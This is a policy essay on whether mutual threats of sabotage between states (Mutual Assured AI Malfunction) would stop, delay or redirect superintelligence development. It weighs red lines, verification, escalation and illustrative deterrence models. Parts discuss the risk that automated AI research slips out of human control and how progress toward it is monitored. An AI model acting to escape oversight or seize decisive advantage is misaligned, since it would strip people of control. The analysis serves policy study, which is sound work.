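# Would Mutual Threats of Sabotage Between AI Powers Halt Superintelligence?

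## What it would mean for deterrence to halt superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several of the world's richest companies are trying. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that states will deter one another from pursuing it by threatening to sabotage any rival that tries. They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Mutual Assured Destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. Other researchers instead want states to agree to stop pursuing superintelligence, and have drafted a treaty.

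Mutual threats of sabotage and an agreement to halt both concern frontier development, meaning work that produces AI systems more capable than any that exist. An agreement to halt is supposed to stop that work. Would threats of sabotage also stop it, or would they only slow it down or push it somewhere else?

### Chips and automated research

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training uses an enormous amount of arithmetic to adjust those numbers until the model predicts text well. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. The arithmetic runs on specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. Leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute that goes into a model and its results on standard tests,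 and say that models have kept improving as compute has grown by fifteen orders of magnitude, a factor of a million billion.

Compute also limits how fast researchers learn. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the process simply: people (or AI systems) have ideas, and chips test them. Ideas without chips stay untested, and chips without ideas have nothing worth running. He borrows an equation from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

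(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

The exponents are rough, but under this equation a developer needs about 66 times the research labour to go ten times faster with the same chips.

Chips are also physical objects. They sit in large datacentres that use a lot of power and show up on satellite images, so a foreign government can find them, inspect them or blow them up, none of which it can do to an algorithm. Most schemes for restraining frontier development, whether by threat or by treaty, start from this fact.

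Automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, could turn a small lead into a large one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this process an intelligence recursion. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if all this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. This is why many people expect a sudden lead to come from automated research. If a state is six months behind a rival whose research has sped up tenfold, those six months are worth five years of progress at the old rate, and the gap may keep growing.

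AI has not yet reached this point, according to *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, but people still chose most of the problems. That judgement may be starting to shift to the models too. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The comparison flatters the models, since Anthropic picked moments when the human had erred and a Claude model judged the answers, but the models are fairly clearly improving.

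METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how one analyses the tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below half, because a company whose researchers speed up will also buy them more chips.

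Forecasts differ more than the measurements do. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) includes a naive extrapolation that reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with each better model speeding up work on the next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

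Whether better algorithms alone could drive such a runaway on a fixed stock of hardware is disputed, and the answer matters a good deal for any scheme that relies on controlling chips. Many algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers in which a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. This dependence on scale counts against a runaway driven by software alone. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

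### Why a rival fears success

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* states that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and everyone's security if it loses control.

Rivals may fear a superintelligence even if its builder controls it, because of what it could invent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence mainly as a way to speed up all weapons research at once, rather than as a weapon itself. It might find a way to track nuclear submarines, locate every mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that works. Any of these could take away a rival's ability to strike back, and would give the builder a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower the others. Nobody knows whether such inventions are possible, but a rival's military leaders may not want to wait to find out.

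The fear of losing control arises because today's safeguards are only partly reliable, and nobody can test the later stages of automated AI research without running the risk that the test is meant to study. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state that starts such a process at full speed will probably lose control. They have not measured this risk, but a rival only needs to find their judgement plausible to fear it.

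These fears justify different policies. A government that worries only about a rival's decisive advantage wants the rival to stop but has every reason to continue its own work. A government that worries about loss of control has reason to want everyone to stop, including its own laboratories. Even so, competition can override caution. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

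### Deterrence, denial, punishment and red lines

Mueller (2018), in *Conventional Deterrence Redux*, defines deterrence as causing someone not to do something because they expect to end up worse off if they do it. His main case is a possible Russian invasion of the Baltic states, which border Russia and are hard for most of their NATO allies to reach. NATO might deploy enough troops there to make an invasion likely to fail, which is deterrence by denial. Or it might accept that it could not hold the territory and threaten losses and reprisals that would outweigh the value of taking it, which is deterrence by punishment. Crossing the border is the red line, the activity that triggers the threatened response. Mueller points out that denial and punishment overlap in practice, since an army that blocks an invader also inflicts casualties on it.

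For AI, a threat to ruin the training run itself is a threat of denial, while a threat to hit something else the builder values, such as its power grid or trade, is a threat of punishment.

Some of Mueller's cautions about deterrence also apply to AI. Deterrence works on an opponent who could act and chooses not to, whereas physically disarming the opponent is what the strategist Thomas Schelling called brute force. A state that bombs a rival's datacentre may well hold back superintelligence, but by then deterrence has failed. The forbidden act must also look worse than restraint, and a government that expects its rival to win the race next year may find restraint intolerable. Finally, deterrence depends on what the opponent believes, and leaders who badly want something tend to overrate their chances of getting it.

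According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a red line must be something others can monitor, the deterring state must communicate it clearly, and it must relate to what that state wants to prevent. The paper's example is training a model that reaches some advanced level of skill in cyberattack. The state must also be able and willing to carry out its threat.

Whether a red line deters or compels depends on where it is drawn. *Crossing the Red Line*, an article on what international law permits, says a line compels when it requires a change from the present or expected course of events. A warning against fully automated AI research would count as deterrence because nobody has achieved it yet, whereas a warning against all frontier development would compel companies to stop work they are already doing.

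### Stopping, delaying, slowing, redirecting

People who say that a policy would "halt" superintelligence can mean different things. For a project that would succeed in four years without interference, a full stop means that frontier development ceases until somebody decides to resume it, so there is no arrival date. A two-year delay moves the date to year six, and halving the pace moves it to year eight. If the pressure makes the developers switch methods, the date becomes unpredictable and might even be earlier. In year three, an observer who asks only whether superintelligence exists could not tell these cases apart.

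Sabotage most obviously causes delay. A state that corrupts a training run destroys months of work, but the builder keeps its researchers and their ideas, and usually its chips. It can start again, perhaps with better algorithms. A long enough series of delays would amount to a stop, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question whether a state could sabotage the same rival repeatedly. In the 2025 proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues write of a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence" and do not intend it to last for decades. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that under the same regime each side's development would slow down and no one would build superintelligence, but a slowdown alone does not guarantee that no one builds it.

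A pace limit is a rule or commitment that deliberately restricts how fast capabilities grow. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. By the equation Tadepalli uses, progress would continue at about 58% of its former speed if research labour stayed the same. It would return to full speed once research labour had grown to about 2.7 times its former level. That is a modest increase if AI systems supply the labour, although those systems also need chips.

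Redirection, in which developers stop one kind of work and shift their effort to another, is the easiest result to miss because the activity being monitored does stop. In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer that reached the limit could shift its effort to reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A threat of sabotage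 could have a similar effect if its red line covered only one kind of training run.

A negotiated halt is an agreement between states to stop all development towards superintelligence, and it must include means of checking and enforcing compliance. It need not be permanent or affect the AI systems that people already use. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. Their objection applies to promises without verification or enforcement, and it leaves open what an agreement with inspectors and penalties could achieve.

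### Four points of comparison

Under threats, treaties or pace limits, one state has to verify that another is keeping within agreed or demanded limits. Counting chips is easier than knowing what they are computing. Dean and Larsen judge that the basic version of their accounting scheme would not withstand determined cheating, and that further measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

Deterrence is stable if the parties keep preferring restraint as technology advances and suspicion grows. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

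An arrangement's legitimacy depends on who accepts it and accepts that others have the right to enforce it. A state threatened with sabotage may not have consented to any terms, unlike a state that has signed a treaty.

It also matters what would end the restraint and who would decide when. Pachocki would keep each limit in force until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. A threat of sabotage includes no such test unless the states making it announce one.

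## The 2025 proposal to deter superintelligence by sabotage

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. *Against racing to AGI* cites this as one of several signs that influential Americans had begun to treat AI as a race their country had to win. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such a project would be too large to hide, and that rivals would sabotage it before it succeeded.

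They did not want governments to leave AI companies alone either, and they had no faith in a voluntary moratorium. Their strategy combines deterrence, efforts to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and other reckless actors, and investment to keep the country competitive in AI. Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND and one of the proposal's main critics, calls deterrence the strategy's linchpin in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

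### Why a state would sabotage its rival

A state that is close to building superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a rival therefore has reason to disable the project before the builder finishes it.

A state building superintelligence can do little to reassure its rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Such a promise is hard to believe because superintelligence might leave other states unable to enforce it.

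Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of those critics, questioned whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that automated AI research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. The case for sabotage therefore depends heavily on automated research. Without it, a lead of a few months would look like the military inequalities that Hendrycks and Khoja describe as harmful but bearable.

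Critics also doubted that governments would see the danger early enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on foreign AI projects, and military hackers little reason to prepare attacks on them, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. That explains how a state would acquire the means of sabotage. But political leaders would decide whether to use them against another nuclear power, and they would first have to believe that the danger was real.

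### From espionage to open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of severity, as an escalation ladder. A state would begin with espionage to find out what its rival is building. It could then turn to covert sabotage, which slows or spoils the work without an obvious culprit, and after that to plainly deliberate cyberattacks. If these failed, it might physically attack datacentres, although Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a last resort that states will probably not need. The most severe step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

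Most of the ladder is deterrence by denial, and only the last step involves punishment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants states to prevent advanced AI development altogether. In its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis sees some value in climbing the ladder one step at a time, because the builder gets a chance to back down and the attacker can find out whether milder measures are enough.

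Covert sabotage is a poor way to warn a rival. Training runs can fail for ordinary reasons, and a developer that blames its own engineers learns nothing about its rival's resolve. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not require anyone to identify the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage discourages a builder whoever is behind it. This seems right for the decision to start a project. But a builder that wants to avoid further attacks has to know which of its activities provoked the last one, and it cannot learn that from an unexplained failure.

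### Is this what happens by default?

The boldest claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that mutual deterrence is the default. It argues that AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and damage, so any state that bids for dominance should expect its rivals to disable the attempt. On this view, states do not have to negotiate a treaty, only recognise the situation they are in. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in Time by the proposal's proponents, makes the slightly more cautious prediction that mutual deterrence will become the default regime as nations recognise the possibility.

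There is little sign that states have threatened or sabotaged one another's AI projects, beyond restricting exports. Abecassis asks why not, but leaves the question for future research. Mazarr finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking in terms of deterrence by sabotage. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese experts suggest that they expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

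This is a problem for the claim because, as *Against racing to AGI* notes, the regime works only if the main players already believe in it. A government that does not expect sabotage will not hold back for fear of it, and its rivals may discover this only after they attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe the default rather differently from the original paper. They write that states left to themselves would fall into "unstructured preemption", which the proposal's measures would convert into something more stable. On this account, states are tempted to sabotage by default, and governments would have to build stable deterrence. CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* is consistent with this, since the head of the Center's sister organisation describes the paper as a call to action rather than a theoretical exercise. It makes sense to judge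 the proposal as a policy that governments could adopt or decline, and to ask what it would require of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They want states to improve their cyber capabilities, which would reduce the need for missiles, and to build large datacentres far from cities in case missiles are still fired. They also want inspections that can distinguish threatening projects from datacentres that only serve consumers. Hendrycks and Khoja also call for continuing talks about red lines, and ask states to avoid hardening their AI projects against attack (for example by burying, dispersing or securing them) in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

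The request about hardening is odd because a government would have to leave some of its most valuable facilities open to attack by its main adversary while securing them against criminals and terrorists who might steal a dangerous model. Better security against thieves will often keep out foreign saboteurs too. Two later RAND proposals take the opposite approach. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending it so that nobody can hope to disable it with a first strike.

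### What the regime forbids and what it allows

Hendrycks and colleagues would limit sabotage to "destabilizing" AI projects. Their clearest example is fully automated AI research by a large fleet of AI systems, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. A state could keep selling AI services and using AI in its economy and armed forces. It could presumably keep training larger models too, as long as rivals did not see them as a bid for dominance.

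*Superintelligence Strategy* can look inconsistent about where deterrence by sabotage would lead. It says the result may be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, but it also recommends measures that "do not halt but stabilize progress" and rejects a voluntary moratorium. It envisions an eventual superintelligence, which states would reach by slowly automating AI research under joint supervision, with little tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits.

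These statements are consistent if the regime is meant to control how states reach superintelligence. Ordinary progress continues, but rivals sabotage anyone who tries to leap ahead alone through automated research, and the leap waits until states are ready to make it together. The rejection of the moratorium concerns how to enforce restraint and does not require supporting a race in the meantime.

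*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, predicts that "no one builds superintelligent AI" under this regime, but concludes that deterrence is more likely to slow progress than to stop it permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect algorithms, hardware and methods for spreading training across many sites to keep improving. At some point, they argue, a developer will be able to pass today's frontier without a large datacentre, and rivals will have lost their most visible target.

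Hendrycks and Khoja hope to forestall destabilising development only "for some years", until states can move to a more verifiable deterrence regime. They argue that the proposal would be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence whatever the consequences. Such a rival would have to divert money from research to security, which would slow the project. If threats focused on the most dangerous methods, the rival would also have a reason to choose safer ones. In practice, they expect that a state facing these pressures would give up its bid for dominance.

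The planned ending also requires the negotiations that the default was supposed to make unnecessary. States would have to agree on how fast to automate research, who would supervise it, what risk they would accept and how to share the gains. Threats of sabotage might make them negotiate, but would not settle these terms. The states would also have limited time if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that better algorithms will eventually make large datacentres unnecessary.

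### Where the red line runs

Much of the criticism concerns the point at which a rival should expect sabotage. Abecassis sets three conditions for such a red line. Others must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also requires, and a state must not be able to do the forbidden thing without crossing it. He concludes that a line at fully automated AI research does badly on all three.

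Whether a state could reach superintelligence without crossing such a line depends on how much people still contribute to the research. A laboratory could hand more and more of the work to AI while keeping a few people to approve the results. Under Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, the work would not be fully autonomous, even if those people approved nearly everything. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps so small that none seems to justify a response.

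The red line also leaves rivals little time to respond. Breakout means moving from permitted activity to the forbidden result before others can respond, and Abecassis thinks the step from AI systems that write software on their own to a decisive weapon could be very short. He finds it plausible that automated research could move too fast for rivals to identify and stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between the start of automated research and superintelligence. If that proves too optimistic, they would use the monitoring arrangements to support earlier red lines with wider margins.

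An earlier line would cover more of the work that the proposal aims to allow. Abecassis points out that AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, and they can add to them after the main training run. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. He therefore favours much earlier lines, drawn around the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres.

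In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that what a state can most easily monitor is a poor guide to how close its rival is to superintelligence. Spies can track chips and datacentres, but they may miss a better algorithm, a new model design or a way of learning more from less data. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior policymakers in Washington.

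A state can overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project and China retaliates. In another scenario, American agencies overlook a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. He fears that a state unsure which error it is making will attack, especially if it suspects that its rival is reasoning the same way and may attack first.

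Automated research is particularly hard to detect. A datacentre running experiments that an AI system designed may look the same from outside as one running experiments that people designed, down to the chips and power use. To tell them apart, a state needs access to the developer's records or to someone inside. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some of them at several sites. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information about its progress. A state that did get someone inside a rival's laboratory could also steal research, which gives the rival a further reason to keep it out.

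Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. Their reply depends on the claim that states would attack one another's projects even without a policy of sabotage, and the evidence for that claim is thin. If states would not attack by default, the policy could make conflict more likely, because a government committed to sabotage might attack when it misreads its rival, whereas it might otherwise only spend more on its own AI.

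Inspections are the proposed remedy for poor visibility, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of attack gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because states need a credible threat to obtain inspections, but the threat isn't credible unless inspections let them tell when the rival has crossed the line. He sees a way out only if states threaten something else, such as other AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He compares that to blackmail, which states have reason to resist, and he would want close scrutiny of any information obtained this way.

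Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with the espionage that states already carry out and working towards formal verification. They say security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to obtain the laboratories' information. This weakens the charge of circularity, since a state with imperfect intelligence could make a limited threat and then use it to gain better access. But this approach works only while security stays poor, and laboratories have strong commercial reasons to improve it.

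*Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests that a rival that hardens its projects and refuses transparency would confirm its hostile intentions. Refusal is easier to see than automated research. But a government might refuse inspectors for innocent reasons, such as fear that they would steal trade secrets. Treating refusal as proof of guilt could then make a dispute over access as dangerous as a bid for superintelligence.

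Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the US power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague a threshold, and want states to narrow the uncertainty through continuing talks. If talks failed, early and limited acts of sabotage would show that the rival had gone too far.

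Neither comparison fits well. An attack on a power grid is deliberate, and everyone can see the damage. But a company that has AI systems do more of its research each month may not think it is approaching any limit. Vague laws work partly because courts decide disputed cases and their decisions guide everyone else. Under the proposal, the state that feels threatened would decide for itself whether its rival had gone too far, and would then carry out the sabotage.

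### How close to the line is AI research in 2026?

Measurements that AI companies published in 2026 give some idea of what a rival would have to interpret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Campbell (2026) reported the August figure for a general audience in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, so a foreign government could have learned it without spying.

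The government would still have to interpret the figure. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people supervised the research that Claude led, so strictly speaking none of the 26% was fully autonomous. The share could rise to 90% without crossing the line that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, as long as people kept supervising. A rival might still reasonably panic at the trend, since the share grew more than twenty-five-fold in six months.

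Anthropic has also given a less dramatic assessment. Its risk report for August, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), says that AI assistance has made the company's research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. AI can evidently lead a quarter of the work without making a quarter of the human researchers unnecessary or causing progress to take off. The August share could include much routine work that was not slowing research down.

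A government could use these findings to support almost any view it already held. The estimate of Claude's share suggests that automated research is approaching fast, while the risk report suggests that the effect on the pace of research is still limited. An analyst cannot determine from either one when a developer will be able to remove its human researchers, or whether the developer would announce that it had done so.

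The figures also go out of date quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete on its own has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year. A project could be well short of the line at one annual inspection and far beyond it at the next.

These numbers also depend on the companies' willingness to publish them. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems, which would make its figures easier to trust. Mutual deterrence would need comparable figures from every leading laboratory in both countries, including those that expect to be sabotaged if they report honestly.

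### Coercion or self-defence

Even a clear and observable line would not settle who had the right to enforce it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND described the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression. They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while a rival that threatens its project is trying to preserve some balance of power. They consider the threat proportionate when the danger is that one state could make itself immune to nuclear retaliation.

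The two sides are partly answering different questions. A threat that makes a government abandon a project is coercive in the ordinary sense, whatever the reason for it, and it is unilateral if nobody else agreed to it. It may still be justified, as the threat to shoot back at an invader is. If Hendrycks and Khoja's argument succeeds, it shows that the coercion is permissible, but not that the threatened government would accept it.

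Their argument also applies to both sides equally. If the United States may sabotage a Chinese bid for dominance, China may sabotage an American one, and most of the leading AI companies are American. The *Time* essay is less even-handed. It describes the framework as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions, and says that the United States must make its position on rival projects clear. A Chinese official who read it might well doubt that the aim was a balance of power.

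Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger, just as nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930, came to seem normal. Until then, a state that attacked a foreign company's datacentre would be punishing something that most of the world considers ordinary business. The company's government would probably claim to be the one acting in self-defence.

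Instead of threatening sabotage, Mazarr would have the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for such pledges to be enough on their own. He is confident in the approach because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, reach some fields long before others, and take years to turn into weapons or goods. In that case, there may never be a moment at which a strike would count as self-defence against an imminent threat. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that automated research could produce an overwhelming lead within months, and if so, a state that kept the pledge could lose its only chance to act.

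## A confrontation between the United States and China, worked through

Suppose the United States leads in AI and an American company begins handing its research over to AI systems. China finds out and warns that it will sabotage the work unless the company stops. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) splits this confrontation into three premises and estimates how likely each is.

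He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

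The result is the chance of a delay of at least six months. A project that takes 30 months instead of 24 meets that threshold, and so does one that never finishes. Delaney separately considers whether the restraint would last for years or decades, and thinks this depends on whether each state could verify that the other was complying. If the restraint had an even chance of lasting that long, the chance of something close to a halt would be about 13%.

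### Where the estimates come from

Whether China expects to lose its power depends partly on how fast AI improves. If automated research produced superintelligence within weeks, China might notice too late. If it took many years, China could probably keep up and would have less to fear. Delaney thinks a period of months to years is likely, which would give Chinese intelligence agencies time to notice. But he notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They may also doubt that even a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. China can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable its missiles might still leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

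China's main reason to attack is that it could not rely on American promises. The United States might try to build a promise into its AI systems by training them to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any new AI that lacked the same rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would restrict itself that much. China's main reason to hold back is fear of retaliation. It might also prefer to steal American models and stay close behind.

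Delaney thinks the United States could back down because American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. A president could also present a slowdown as a response to safety worries, which would make it look less like surrender. But hawks might win the argument in Washington, or American officials might think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to little.

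There is no historical record from which to calculate any of these probabilities, so the table below shows how much the answer changes when they change. Only the top row is Delaney's.

| | China expects to lose its power | China attacks | The US backs down | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimates | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| All ten points higher | 80% | 70% | 70% | 39% |
| All ten points lower | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
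| The US vows to retaliate, and China ignores it | 70% | 60% | 30% | 13% |
| The US vows to retaliate, and China takes it seriously | 70% | 30% | 30% | 6% |

Fairly small disagreements about each premise therefore move the result from 15% to 39%. Delaney describes the premises as "largely independent", but he also links the last two rows by saying that China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The estimates can still be multiplied, because each one assumes that the earlier premises hold, but anyone who changes one estimate should usually change the others too. For example, clear evidence of runaway automated research would make China more likely to attack, and might also make Americans less willing to give up what they were about to win.

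The 25% also leaves out the best result for supporters of deterrence. Delaney's second premise holds only if China attacks and the attacks cause a delay. If the United States expected an attack and decided not to race, the premise would be false even though deterrence had worked. Delaney mentions this possibility, but says the best American strategy might be not to race "visibly," which could mean either real restraint or a secret project.

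### How repeated attacks slow a project

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows why it is much easier to delay a project than to stop it. Suppose that a project needs T months of undisturbed work, that an attack comes every t months, and that each attack costs d months. In every t months, the developer makes only t − d months of progress. It is working at a fraction 1 − d/t of its normal speed, so the project takes

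T / (1 − d/t) months.

If a project needs 24 months of work and loses two months to sabotage every six months, it makes four months of progress in each six and takes 36 months. If each attack sets the project back four months, it takes 72 months, and if each sets it back five, it takes 144. Sabotage prevents the project from ever finishing only if the delay from each attack is at least as long as the time between attacks, so that each attack wipes out all progress since the last one.

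Delaney's threshold is much lower than this. Sabotage has to waste only a fifth of the developer's time, or about five weeks in every six months, to turn 24 months into 30.

The model assumes that nothing else changes, which is unlikely over several years. If automated research cut the time needed without sabotage from 24 months to 12, the developer would finish in 18 months despite losing two months in every six. China would face superintelligence six months earlier than it first feared, even though it had kept up its sabotage. To keep the date from moving earlier, it would have to attack more often or do more damage each time.

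Sabotage can also change who is ahead. Suppose the American project needs 24 months of undisturbed work and the Chinese project needs 30. If only China carries out attacks, and the American project loses a third of its time, it takes 36 months and China gets there first. The United States would have good reason to see the sabotage as a way for China to win the race, and Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate. If both countries lose a third of their time, the American project takes 36 months and the Chinese one takes 45, so the American lead grows from six months to nine.

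### When a threat changes the builder's mind

So far the builder has carried on regardless. Another illustrative model asks when a threat would persuade it not to start. Let V be what a state gains if it wins the race, L what it loses if a rival sabotages its project, and R what it loses if it holds back while the rival proceeds. Let q be the chance that sabotage succeeds. On average, trying is worth (1 − q)V − qL, while holding back is worth −R. The threat deters only if holding back is worth more, which requires

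q > (V + R) / (V + L).

Suppose that V is 100 and L is 50. If the rival is also holding back, R is zero, and sabotage has to succeed more than 67% of the time. If R is 25, the figure rises to 83%. If R is 50, holding back is as bad as being sabotaged. The figure then reaches 100%, and no threat is enough, because the government loses nothing by trying.

Mutual threats can restrain both countries only if each believes that the other is restrained too. Even if China had excellent hackers and was determined to use them, it could still fail to deter an American government convinced that China would build superintelligence first.

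Such a conviction could easily be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. It traces much of the race talk to American sources, including technology companies with an interest in it. The United States has not been consistent either, since it has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But R depends on what American leaders believe, so they could become impossible to deter by persuading themselves of something false.

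If the only threat is to ruin its project, a state may not be deterred even when its rival shows restraint. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, the RAND critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses essentially as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, because either way it loses the programme. On this view, L is larger than R only by the money and effort wasted on the attempt. If R is 50 and L is 60, sabotage has to succeed 94% of the time to deter the state. If the rival then stops too, both losses might fall by 50, because the state would not fall behind in either case, but that would lower the required success rate only to 91%.

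A state could lower this figure by threatening punishment. If attacks on the power grid or a wider war added 100 to the loss of 60, with R still at 50, sabotage would have to succeed only 58% of the time. But the threat would no longer be relatively limited, as the original was.

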